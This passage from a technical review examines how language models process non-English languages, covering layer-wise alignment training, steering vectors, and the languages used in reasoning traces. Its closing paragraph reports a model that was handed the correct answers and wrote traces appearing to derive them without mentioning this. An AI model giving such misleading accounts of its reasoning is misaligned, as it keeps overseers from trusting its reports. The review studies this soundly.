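| 32 | 62.0 | 80.2 | 3.3 |
| No alignment | 60.2 | 79.6 | |

Slot filling was worse with alignment at layer 8 than with no alignment, and slightly better with alignment at the last layer than at the middle one, layer 16. The main advantages of layer 16 were more even gains across languages and improved alignment in several earlier layers as well.

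The method's name is a little misleading about what it trains. Every layer has small trainable additions to its weights, but a loss at layer 16 can only change those in layers 1 to 16. The alignment steps therefore train the first half of the model to produce better-aligned states in the middle. They do not train the later layers, where much of the task-solving would take place under MWork.

### What a repair shows about the fault

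Each method suggests a different weak point. *LinguaMap* points to the last layers, while Liu and Niehues point to incomplete convergence by the middle layers. The neuron experiments point to small sets of weights in many layers and don't identify a single faulty stage. These conclusions can all be true because the methods address different failures. Qwen3 32B often finds the right answer but writes it in English. A model learning slot filling may never connect a Welsh request to what it learned in Spanish.

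But a repair can also work in a different place from the fault. In *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, Stap and Monz (2025) fine-tuned TowerBase 7B, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual training, on translation between 12 languages. Before training, 65% of its translations between the six languages absent from Tower's own translation tuning were in the wrong language. Training on the 30 directions between the other six languages reduced this to 31%, and training on all 132 directions reduced it to zero.

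*LinguaMap* repairs this kind of failure in the last two layers. Yet Stap and Monz compared hidden states before and after training and found that the middle layers had changed most. Similarity was lowest at layer 12 of 32, where it averaged 0.91 over three training mixes. A value of 1 would mean no change apart from a linear transformation. They attribute the better translations to greater overlap between languages in the middle layers.

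A change in the states at layer 12 can come from new weights in any of the first 12 layers, so it does not show that the middle weights changed most. The changes there may also have improved the content of the translations without affecting their language. Still, in the patching experiments, information about the output language reached the end of a translation prompt well before the last layers, so training could plausibly correct the language in those earlier layers too. Restoring the original weights of the last few layers in the tuned model would show whether it still translates into the right language.

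## Steering middle layers at inference time to improve non-English performance

The effect of steering is easier to trace than that of fine-tuning because researchers add a known vector at a known layer. If the middle layers work best on English-like states, pushing a Thai question's states towards English in those layers should improve performance. Several groups have found that this kind of steering helps, but others have reported gains from pushing states away from English, which a simple staged account does not easily explain.

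### Building a language vector

Most methods compute the steering vector from parallel inputs, such as the same questions in English and Thai, by averaging the differences between their hidden states at a chosen layer:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(English question i) − h(Thai question i)]

After adding v with strength α to the state of a new Thai question, some researchers also rescale the result to its original length, so that later layers do not receive an unusually long or short state:

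h̃ = (h + αv) · |h| / |h + αv|

Suppose a state has only two numbers. The first is negative for English and positive for Thai, and the second measures how strongly the state represents the arithmetic operation needed to answer the question.

| | English | Thai | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (−2, 4) | (2, 2) | (−4, 2) |
| Question 2 | (−1, 6) | (3, 6) | (−4, 0) |

The average difference is v = (−4, 1). A new Thai question has the state (3, 4), which has length 5. Steering with α = 0.5 gives (1, 4.5), which has length 4.61, and rescaling to length 5 gives (1.08, 4.88). This reduces the Thai component from 3 to 1.08, but also increases the operation component from 4 to 4.88. Averaging cancels what varies from question to question but preserves any systematic difference between the two languages, so a "language vector" can encode more than language. With α = −0.5, the state before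 rescaling would be (5, 3.5), which is more Thai and represents the operation less strongly.

### Steering towards English

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) steered three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5. They used three tests: Belebele, a version of MMLU in 15 languages, and the commonsense test HellaSwag in 10. For each test, they built the steering vectors from the last prompt token of 50 parallel questions and evaluated the models on other questions.

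In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy peaked at a steering strength between 2 and 3, and the answers became more consistent with the model's English answers. Reversing the vector lowered accuracy markedly. The gains, which Lim and colleagues report mainly as plots, were larger in smaller models. In Qwen2.5 32B, steering sometimes made answers more consistent with English but less accurate. Larger models may have less room to improve, or adding a vector may suit their internal states less well. Logit lens results also showed more weight on native-language answers in the larger models' middle layers, so these models may depend less on an English-like space.

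The sweeps over steering strengths and layers used the evaluation questions, and the paper describes no separate set for choosing these settings. The tests cannot show whether steering changes the output language, because every answer is a single letter.

Written solutions do reveal this problem. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, therefore use two vectors. The first pushes the state towards English. The second, built from instructions to answer in the target language or in English, pushes it back a few layers later. For Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the best layers were about 20 and 23. These are its results on MGSM, with accuracy averaged over seven languages:

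| | Accuracy | Answers in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.9% | 84.7% |
| English vector only | 71.3% | 26.2% |
| Both vectors | 70.0% | 92.7% |

With the first vector alone, the model mostly wrote its solutions in English, which often helps by itself. With both vectors, it kept about 3 of the 4.4 points gained and used the right language more often than before. The method raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points across six models, three of which also process images, and four mathematics benchmarks in eight languages. The average gain in Thai and Swahili was 7.5 points.

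Li and colleagues built the text models' vectors from 100 of MGSM's 250 problems. They also tuned the layers and strengths on MGSM, and they describe no separate validation set. Results on MSVAMP, another set of word problems, are therefore a fairer test. For example, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.9% to 74.2% on MSVAMP in German.

The model is also unlikely to solve the problem in English between the two vectors, because they are only three layers apart and MWork assigns most of the network to task-solving.

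Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tried to transfer a model's reasoning from English to other languages without transferring the English itself. They looked for problems that the model solved in English but not in another language, such as Korean. They selected sparse autoencoder features that were among the strongest in the English solutions but not in the failed Korean ones, and discarded the most frequent of these features. They then added the average English–Korean difference in the remaining features at layer 20 while the model wrote its answer.

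On MGSM, this steering raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 78.4% to 82.4% in Thai, from 76.4% to 78.4% in Korean and from 75.6% to 79.2% in Swahili. Qwen2.5 7B gained 0.4 to 4.4 points in the same languages. Both models also improved on harder mathematics problems and psychology questions. The output language hardly changed in most settings, although the share of Vietnamese text fell from 99.0% to 89.7% in one test that used Spanish instead of English as the source.

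These gains may be somewhat inflated because Song and colleagues chose the features using right and wrong answers on the benchmark and described no held-out set. Still, Spanish features often worked about as well as English ones. Of the 28 features selected for English and Korean, 25 were active in both languages, usually more weakly in Korean. The method may therefore strengthen shared features rather than make Korean states more English.

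Adding one vector moves every state by the same amount. INCLINE, a method by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), instead fits a matrix W that maps target-language states H(T) as closely as possible onto the matching English states H(E):

W = the matrix that minimises |H(T)W − H(E)|²

The change that INCLINE's mapping makes depends on the state it is applied to. Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, tested an adaptation of this mapping at the last layer of Gemma 3 12B. It raised accuracy on PAWS-X, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, from 54.8% to 67.5%. On XNLI, accuracy barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.8%. They chose the strength on separate validation questions, and the answers were again single letters. INCLINE was not designed around the last layer, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the original method works.

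### Removing the language component

Another option is to remove the part of a state that lies along the language vector:

h′ = h − [(h · v) / |v|²] v

In the example, removal turns (3, 4) into (1.12, 4.47), which is almost the same state that steering towards English with α = 0.5 produced before rescaling. Removal is in effect steering with a strength that depends on the state, which here is 8/17, or about 0.47.

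Weixiang Zhao, Jiahe Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Less Language Is More* that separating language from reasoning improves models' reasoning in many languages. A gain from removing the language component could fit both the neutral-space reading, which it seems to support, and the biased-space reading. If a model's shared space lies close to English, removing the Thai component can produce nearly the same state as moving towards English.

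### Steering towards the target language

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave models six solved examples in English followed by a question in another language. They built a vector pointing from English to the question's language and usually got the best results by adding it to the states of the English examples. The tests covered 19 languages in total, and these are the average accuracies before and after steering:

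| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 61.0% → 65.9% | 69.0% → 71.8% | 81.6% → 84.2% |
| MSVAMP | 65.8% → 68.6% | 75.2% → 76.7% | 82.1% → 83.9% |
| XNLI | 61.4% → 64.3% | 74.8% → 75.5% | 72.7% → 74.7% |

Kirtane and Huang's study is the most careful of these in its choice of settings. They divided each benchmark into separate parts for building vectors, choosing settings and testing. They chose the layer, strength and token positions separately for each language, but one setting shared by all languages also beat the baseline. Only about 84 MGSM questions per language remained for testing, so a difference of a few points in one language means little. Over three repetitions with Llama, the average gain on MGSM was 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 7.8.

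When Llama itself translated the examples into the question's language, it scored 66.1% on MGSM, almost the same as with steering. The worked solutions in the examples stayed in English throughout, so the study does not test whether steering preserves the output language.

Wang and Koehn also steered towards the target language, but after the model had read the whole prompt. Using 500 parallel sentences, they found the three sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the target language and the average of the other languages. They turned these differences into a vector and added it at the last prompt token in the last layer. The results for Gemma 3 12B were:

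| Test | Languages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 9 | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| XNLI | 9 | 45.6% | 49.8% |
| PAWS-X | 5 | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| MGSM | 4 | 80.5% | 81.1% |

With steering, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 58.8% to 62.2% on XCOPA. Wang and Koehn chose the steering strength for each language on validation questions and tested it on other questions. Only MGSM required a written answer, and there they report accuracy but not how often the model used the right language.

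These gains contrast with the failures of Mondal and colleagues, whose fixed neuron activations erased differences between states that an added vector preserves.

### Why opposite directions can both help

Different tasks cannot fully explain why steering in different directions helped. Qwen2.5 7B improved on MGSM both when Li and colleagues steered it towards English and back, and when Kirtane and Huang steered its English examples towards the target language. However, the prompts differed. In the second study, the examples and the question were in different languages, so steering may have helped mainly by making them more alike.

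If so, adding the same vector to the question should not help, because it moves the question further from the English examples. But doing this raised Llama's average from 61.0% to 63.9%, while steering only the examples raised it to 64.8%. Matching the languages may explain some of the gain, but probably not all.

Different layers are a more promising explanation. Li and colleagues also reversed their English vector and added it in the early layers of Qwen2.5 7B. This raised the model's average over eight languages on MGSM from 67.9% to 70.9%, close to the 71.0% from their usual method. They suggest that early layers shift the question's representation too far towards English and distort its meaning, and that steering away from English preserves detail. This is hard to reconcile with MWork's understanding stage. The explanation also fails to generalise, because the same reversal lowered a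 related image model's average on a different benchmark from 52.0% to 48.1%.

Steering early layers towards the target language does not always help either. Lim and colleagues improved Gemma 2 2B's performance by steering towards English at layers 6 and 10 of 26, and found that steering in the opposite direction reduced it.

The vectors may also be less opposite than their names suggest. Lim and colleagues used the last token, where the model is about to answer, while Kirtane and Huang averaged over every token in a set of examples. When Kirtane and Huang used the last token instead, steering Llama towards the target language lowered its MGSM average to 59.9%, consistent with the harm Lim and colleagues saw in that direction. A last-token vector probably contains more information about the coming answer, such as the second number in the worked example, and reversing the vector would weaken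 that information too.

**Better task formatting** explains the largest gains of all. Wang and Koehn add the same vector to every question in a given language, after the last layer has finished. Only the output step remains. By the same arithmetic as for *fleur* and "flower", steering changes the gap between the scores of answers A and B by

αv · (u(A) − u(B))

where the output vectors u(A) and u(B) include the fixed weights of the final rescaling step. That step also divides the state by a positive number, which cannot change which letter is ahead. The change in the gap is the same for every question. Steering therefore adds a fixed bonus to one letter, and it can only raise accuracy by correcting a tendency to choose the other letter too often.

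The information needed for the better scores was already in the final states, so the 11-point gain on XCOPA and the 8-point gain on PAWS-X do not reflect better understanding of the target language. The low baselines also support this. Gemma solved 80.5% of MGSM problems but did little better than guessing on two-choice questions, which Wang and Koehn gave it without the chat format it was trained to use. On MGSM, which has no answer letters for the model to be biased towards, the gain was only 0.6 points.

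How closely a feature is tied to a language hardly matters in this setting. Removing the most distinctive Estonian feature raised accuracy in Estonian from 55.8% to 66.3%. A control that changed only the length of the final state had almost no effect, but that was guaranteed because changing the length cannot reverse the order of two scores.

The argument does not apply to the INCLINE-style mapping, which changes each state differently, or to vectors added in earlier layers, since later layers can respond to them differently for each question. But those vectors can still shift a model's preference for certain letters. Lim and colleagues used only lettered answers, so reporting how often the model chose each letter before and after steering would help check for this shift.

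**A general effect of perturbation** accounts for part of the remaining gains. Kirtane and Huang repeated their MGSM test on Llama with vectors from other languages and with random vectors of the same length:

| Vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Random | 62.4% |
| Most distant language | 62.1% |
| Nearest language | 63.6% |
| Own language | 65.9% |

Random vectors produced 1.4 of the 4.9 points gained, and vectors for a distant language did no better, so most of the gain depends on choosing the right language. On XNLI, by contrast, random vectors raised Llama's score by 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 for language vectors. Almost any disturbance may help there if the model overuses one of the three labels.

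Song and colleagues ran similar controls with Gemma 2 9B on 311 harder mathematics problems:

| | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Selected English features | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Random features | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Reversed vector | 46.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% |

The selected features clearly beat random ones only in Korean. In Thai, the model solved three more problems with them than with no steering, and in Vietnamese, random features did slightly better. The reversed vector lowered all three scores, though by only four to six problems each, which suggests that the direction matters.

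Steering direction therefore seems to affect performance in mathematics, where the model writes out a solution, but the published gains combine this effect with others. A better comparison would use one model and one set of questions, steer in both directions at every layer, include random vectors, and test both written and multiple-choice answers.

### What layer sweeps show about the boundaries

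If only the middle layers solve tasks in an English-like space, steering towards English should help only there. Lim and colleagues did find the largest effects in the middle layers of Gemma 2. But when Song and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at five of its 42 layers, they found gains over a much broader range. Without steering, the model solved 76.4% of the Korean MGSM problems. Steering at layer 4, 12, 20 or 34 raised this to between 78% and 80%, while steering at layer 38 lowered it. Layer 20 was best overall across the target languages, but the Korean scores show no sharp start to a middle stage.

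If steering at an early layer improves performance, that is only weak evidence about where the vector acts, because the vector remains in the residual stream. A vector added at layer 4 may have no useful effect until layer 20. The recall vector of Lu and colleagues, added at layer 3, could also have acted late. The loss of the gain when steering at late layers is more informative. By layer 38, Gemma may have too few layers left to use the added features.

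Wang and Koehn tested steering at every layer of Gemma 3 12B on XCOPA and got almost equal gains at layer 6 (13.9 points) and layer 47, the last layer (13.4 points). These results cannot show that useful target-language processing happens at both ends of the model, because steering at the last layer only raises the score of one answer letter.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a way to choose the layer before testing any steering. At each layer, it builds a vector for each of 21 languages by subtracting the average state of the other languages. It then computes the correlations between these vectors and measures how much of the variation lies along one shared direction:

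f = largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix / sum of all eigenvalues

A high f means that the language vectors have much in common, and 1 − f measures how distinct they are. The method chooses layers where f is 0.5, on the grounds that steering needs both shared meaning and a way to tell languages apart. These are layers 13 to 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and layers near 14 and 23 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

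In translation and summarisation tests, steering the middle layers gave the best balance between producing the intended language and preserving the quality of the text when the target language differed from the prompt's. When the target was the language already used in the prompt, the best layers shifted later in Llama and earlier in Gemma.

The best layer to steer also depends on the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, Kirtane and Huang most often chose layer 5 for mathematics and layer 10 for XNLI, both earlier than the layers that worked best for changing the output language. They tried only every fifth layer, so these numbers are approximate.

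The 0.5 threshold is a convenient definition of balance, as the paper acknowledges, and it depends partly on the number of languages. If every pair of language vectors had the same positive correlation r, then for N languages

f = [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

f reaches 0.5 when r is 0.475 with 21 languages, but when r is only 0.375 with five. Adding languages can therefore change which layer is chosen even though the model stays the same, so the crossing point is a useful guide for steering but not a natural boundary between stages.

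Researchers could locate a boundary more directly by adding a vector at one layer, subtracting it at another, and varying both layers. Li and colleagues' two-step method is similar, but its second vector comes from a different source and does not exactly cancel the first. If English-like states helped only between layers 10 and 20, extending the steered range beyond those layers should not improve performance further, and moving it outside them should remove the gain.

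## Models that reason in writing: stages in the text and stages in the layers

The stages discussed so far lie within a single pass through the model. Many recent models also write a long **reasoning trace** before they reply, which spreads their work over thousands of passes. Researchers divide this text into understanding, reasoning and generation too, but these stages are stretches of text rather than groups of layers.

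### One prompt, two kinds of stage

Suppose a user asks *Buibui watatu wana miguu mingapi?*, which is Swahili for "How many legs do three spiders have?" A reasoning model might write in English that the question is about the legs of three spiders, calculate 3 × 8 = 24, and then reply in Swahili. In the text, the English sentence is the understanding stage, the calculation is the reasoning stage, and the reply is the generation stage.

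But every token of this text passes through all of the model's layers (36 in Qwen3 8B). To write "legs" in the first sentence, the model has to take in the Swahili question, work out what comes next and produce an English word. If the layers have three stages, all three run for every token, whether it belongs to the text's understanding stage, the calculation or the reply.

An English trace also leaves less for the layer stages to do. Once the model has restated the question in English, it can mostly work from its own text, so it has to convert from Swahili mainly at the start and into Swahili only at the end.

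The two kinds of stage are easy to confuse because researchers use the same words for both. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of Korean, places "internal translation" in the early layers, where Korean and Chinese hidden states are already similar to English ones. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase for the English restatement in the trace.

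The trace may be in neither English nor the language of the prompt. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) reports that Claude reasoned partly in Russian about questions in Kazakh. The researchers noticed this because one of them is fluent in both languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) separately measures whether the final answer is correct, whether it is in the requested language, and whether the trace is in that language.

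### How much of the gap comes from understanding

Kang and colleagues tried to divide the gap between English and other languages among the three text stages. They tested models that reason mostly in English, including Qwen3 4B, in ten languages. To remove failures of understanding, they started the trace with a sentence introducing the model's understanding of the question, followed by the question in English. To remove failures of generation, they took the answer from the trace instead of the final reply.

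Let S(0) be a language's accuracy with neither change, S(E) its accuracy with the English restatement, S(T) with the answer taken from the trace, and S(ET) with both. The gap H is the accuracy of the best language minus S(0). The shares are then

understanding = ½ [(S(E) − S(0)) + (S(ET) − S(T))] / H

generation = ½ [(S(T) − S(0)) + (S(ET) − S(E))] / H

reasoning = 1 − understanding − generation

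with negative values for the first two set to zero. Each of these two averages the effect of one change with and without the other, which is known as a Shapley decomposition.

On the easiest problems in PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, Qwen3 4B scored 29.3% in Swahili and 96.5% in English, a gap of 67.2 points. The English restatement raised the Swahili score to 88.0%, taking the answer from the trace raised it to 31.7%, and doing both raised it to 90.1%. The restatement therefore added 58.7 points alone and 58.4 points when the answer was also taken from the trace. Understanding accounts for the average of these, about 58.6 points or 87% of the gap. Generation accounts for 3% and reasoning for the remaining 10%.

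The published scores imply much smaller shares for some other languages:

| | No help | With English restatement | Gap to English (points) | Due to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.0% | 89.6% | 8.5 | 22% |
| Japanese | 85.3% | 91.5% | 11.2 | 55% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% | 26.6 | 68% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% | 67.2 | 87% |

Understanding was the largest source of the gap in most of Kang and colleagues' tests. When they combined languages, they gave more weight to those with larger gaps.

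The reasoning share is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it also includes scoring errors and flaws in the translated questions. The understanding share may also include trouble that the Swahili wording causes during the calculation. Having the English version in the trace removes this trouble too, because the model can consult it at every later step.

The result still has a practical use. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect misunderstandings from the model's last hidden state. Translating only the 19% of questions it flagged raised average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%, while translating every question gave 89.4%. Users may not notice such misunderstandings. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning trace full of doubt about the Swahili wording, followed by a confident wrong answer.

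### English problems, reasoning in other languages

The traces in that study were all in English, so it could not show whether models reason less well in other languages. *Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the language of the problem and the language of the trace independently. It controlled the language of the trace by starting it with a phrase such as "I will start thinking in Swahili", written in the chosen language.

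Qwen3 4B solved 53.6% of medium-difficulty PolyMath problems when both the problem and the reasoning trace were in English. It solved 29.2% when the problem was in Swahili or Telugu and the trace was in English, but only 2.0% when the problem was in English and the trace was in Swahili or Telugu. Failure to understand the problem cannot explain the 2.0% result, since those problems were in English.

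Much of the collapse seems to come from difficulty in writing long Swahili text. In a separate set of runs, Zhang and colleagues stopped traces that had begun to repeat themselves and let the model try again. This raised accuracy from 4.8% to 35.2% in Swahili, but only from 8.0% to 8.8% in Telugu.

Training also helps a great deal. The Swahili model that Lasbordes and colleagues trained before swapping its middle layers solved 47.7% of competition problems while reasoning in Swahili, compared with 59.7% for its counterpart that reasoned in English. In *ReasonXL* (2026), two models trained to reason in German or Italian matched or exceeded their original overall performance in English. The first phase of training, on written examples, lowered their science scores by up to 34 points, but reinforcement learning recovered the loss.

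### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model sometimes has the answer before its written reasoning reaches it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* calls this latent reasoning and tests for it in 11 languages, using versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made each model reason in the language of the question, then cut off the written reasoning at various points and asked for the answer immediately.

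With no trace at all, the 32-billion-parameter model solved about a fifth of the MGSM problems on the first attempt in English and several other widely used languages. To exclude cases where the model could simply copy the answer from its own text, the study defines a latent reasoning score,

LRS = ∫ a(r) [1 − g(r)] dr

where r runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the trace that remains. a(r) is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, and g(r) is the share of those correct cases in which the answer already appears in the visible text. If a is 60% at some cut and the answer is already visible in a quarter of the correct cases, that cut contributes 45%.

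These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model, where AIME is a set of competition problems and accuracy is the average of a(r) over all cuts:

| | MGSM accuracy | MGSM LRS | AIME accuracy | AIME LRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

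The paper concludes that latent reasoning is much weaker in languages with little training data. But its score, LRS, also falls when a model solves fewer problems. Dividing LRS by accuracy gives the share of successes that came before the answer was visible, which was 79% in Swahili and 71% in English. So when the model succeeded in Swahili, it depended no more on having written the answer down than it did in English.

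The score also depends on how a model writes. Nemotron 32B, which has the same base model but different training, was more accurate in English (0.88) but had an LRS of only 0.11. This is because it tends to write the answer early and then keep checking it.

Some early answers come from memory. The researchers took MGSM questions that the model had solved without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each, intending to change the answer. Again without a trace, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts for 32% of the English questions and 37% of the Swahili ones. These figures are somewhat too high because about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. When the researchers reworded the questions instead, accuracy stayed above 80% in both languages, so the model was not just recognising the original wording.

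Latent reasoning happens in the layers, so the study also examined them with the logit lens. The correct answer rose through the rankings in a similar way in every language. This supports a shared order of processing, but it is not evidence about conversion into the output language, because the answers are numbers and look the same in all 11 languages.

The researchers take the greater similarity of widely used languages to English as a sign of an English-centred pathway, so they also checked whether this similarity depended on the model answering correctly. For German, it was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so it may reflect how alike the two languages are more than how the model reaches an answer. For Thai, it was higher when the model answered correctly. This fits the English-centred account better, although easy problems could produce both similar states and correct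 answers.

### Training a model to reason in Japanese

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* examines what is needed to change the language of the reasoning trace. Its model, CAT-Thinking, started from Swallow, a version of Qwen3 8B further trained on Japanese text. CAT-Thinking was trained first on reasoning traces translated into Japanese, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the right format, reasoning in Japanese and correct answers.

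The Japanese text was essential in this setup. Swallow switched to reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. When the researcher applied the same first stages to the original Qwen3 8B, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps.

CAT-Thinking reasoned in Japanese on every benchmark, even when the prompt was in English. It remained competitive on most English tests but did worse than the English-reasoning models on the Japanese versions of a science test and a mathematics test. Reasoning in Japanese did not help with Japanese culture either. It scored 86.7% on a test of everyday moral judgements from Japan, compared with 88.3% for Swallow, and 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, compared with 97.9%. According to the study, training mainly on mathematics, code and logic may have caused these lower scores.

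The loss in performance may be larger than these comparisons suggest. By default, the tests limited output to 4,096 tokens, about the length CAT-Thinking had learned to stay within. Qwen3 tends to write much longer traces, so the limit may have cut some off before they reached an answer.

The study then applied the logit lens at the start of the trace to see where in the layers the change had occurred. The table shows the average preference for non-English tokens in CAT-Thinking minus that in Swallow, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference:

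| Test | All layers | Middle layers (40–70% of depth) | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, English | +0.003 | −0.098 | +0.435 |
| Science, Japanese | +0.059 | −0.053 | +0.569 |
| Competition mathematics | +0.057 | +0.021 | +0.341 |
| Programming | +0.141 | +0.033 | +0.553 |

The two models' curves were similar through most of the network and diverged mainly in the last few layers, as expected if late layers determine the output language. The original Qwen3 8B shifted towards English earlier than either model.

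However, CAT-Thinking was trained from Swallow, so similar middle layers are unsurprising. The final layers were also bound to differ, because one model was about to write Japanese and the other English. CAT-Thinking opened 85% of its traces by asking whether it was permitted to solve the problem, so at the first token the lens may mostly show the model preparing this stock phrase.

According to the study, these results are only suggestive, and the lens cannot reliably separate Japanese from Chinese tokens. By eye, CAT-Thinking's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while many of the other two models' tokens looked Chinese, but this could not be confirmed with a count.

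### From the text back to the layers

Written reasoning can show that a stage in the layers is incomplete. The jump from 29.3% to 88.0% is evidence that the early layers do not convert the Swahili question perfectly, much as the gains from translating prompts were for older models. When a model solves a new problem without writing out any reasoning, its layers must have done the reasoning.

A model's written reasoning cannot show which layers caused an error. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3 1.7B was given a Korean problem about a candle that gets 2 centimetres shorter every hour. The model wrote "each minute" in its trace and calculated that the candle would get 480 centimetres shorter in four hours, instead of 8. The early layers may have failed to recognise the Korean word for "hour", or they may have recognised it and later layers produced the wrong English word. Researchers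 could test this by patching in states from the English version of the problem, one layer at a time, and checking which patches change "minute" to "hour" in the trace.

The trace may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The Japanese study created training examples for a second Japanese model by giving a model the correct answers in its instructions. That model wrote traces that appeared to work towards the answers and did not mention that it had been given them.
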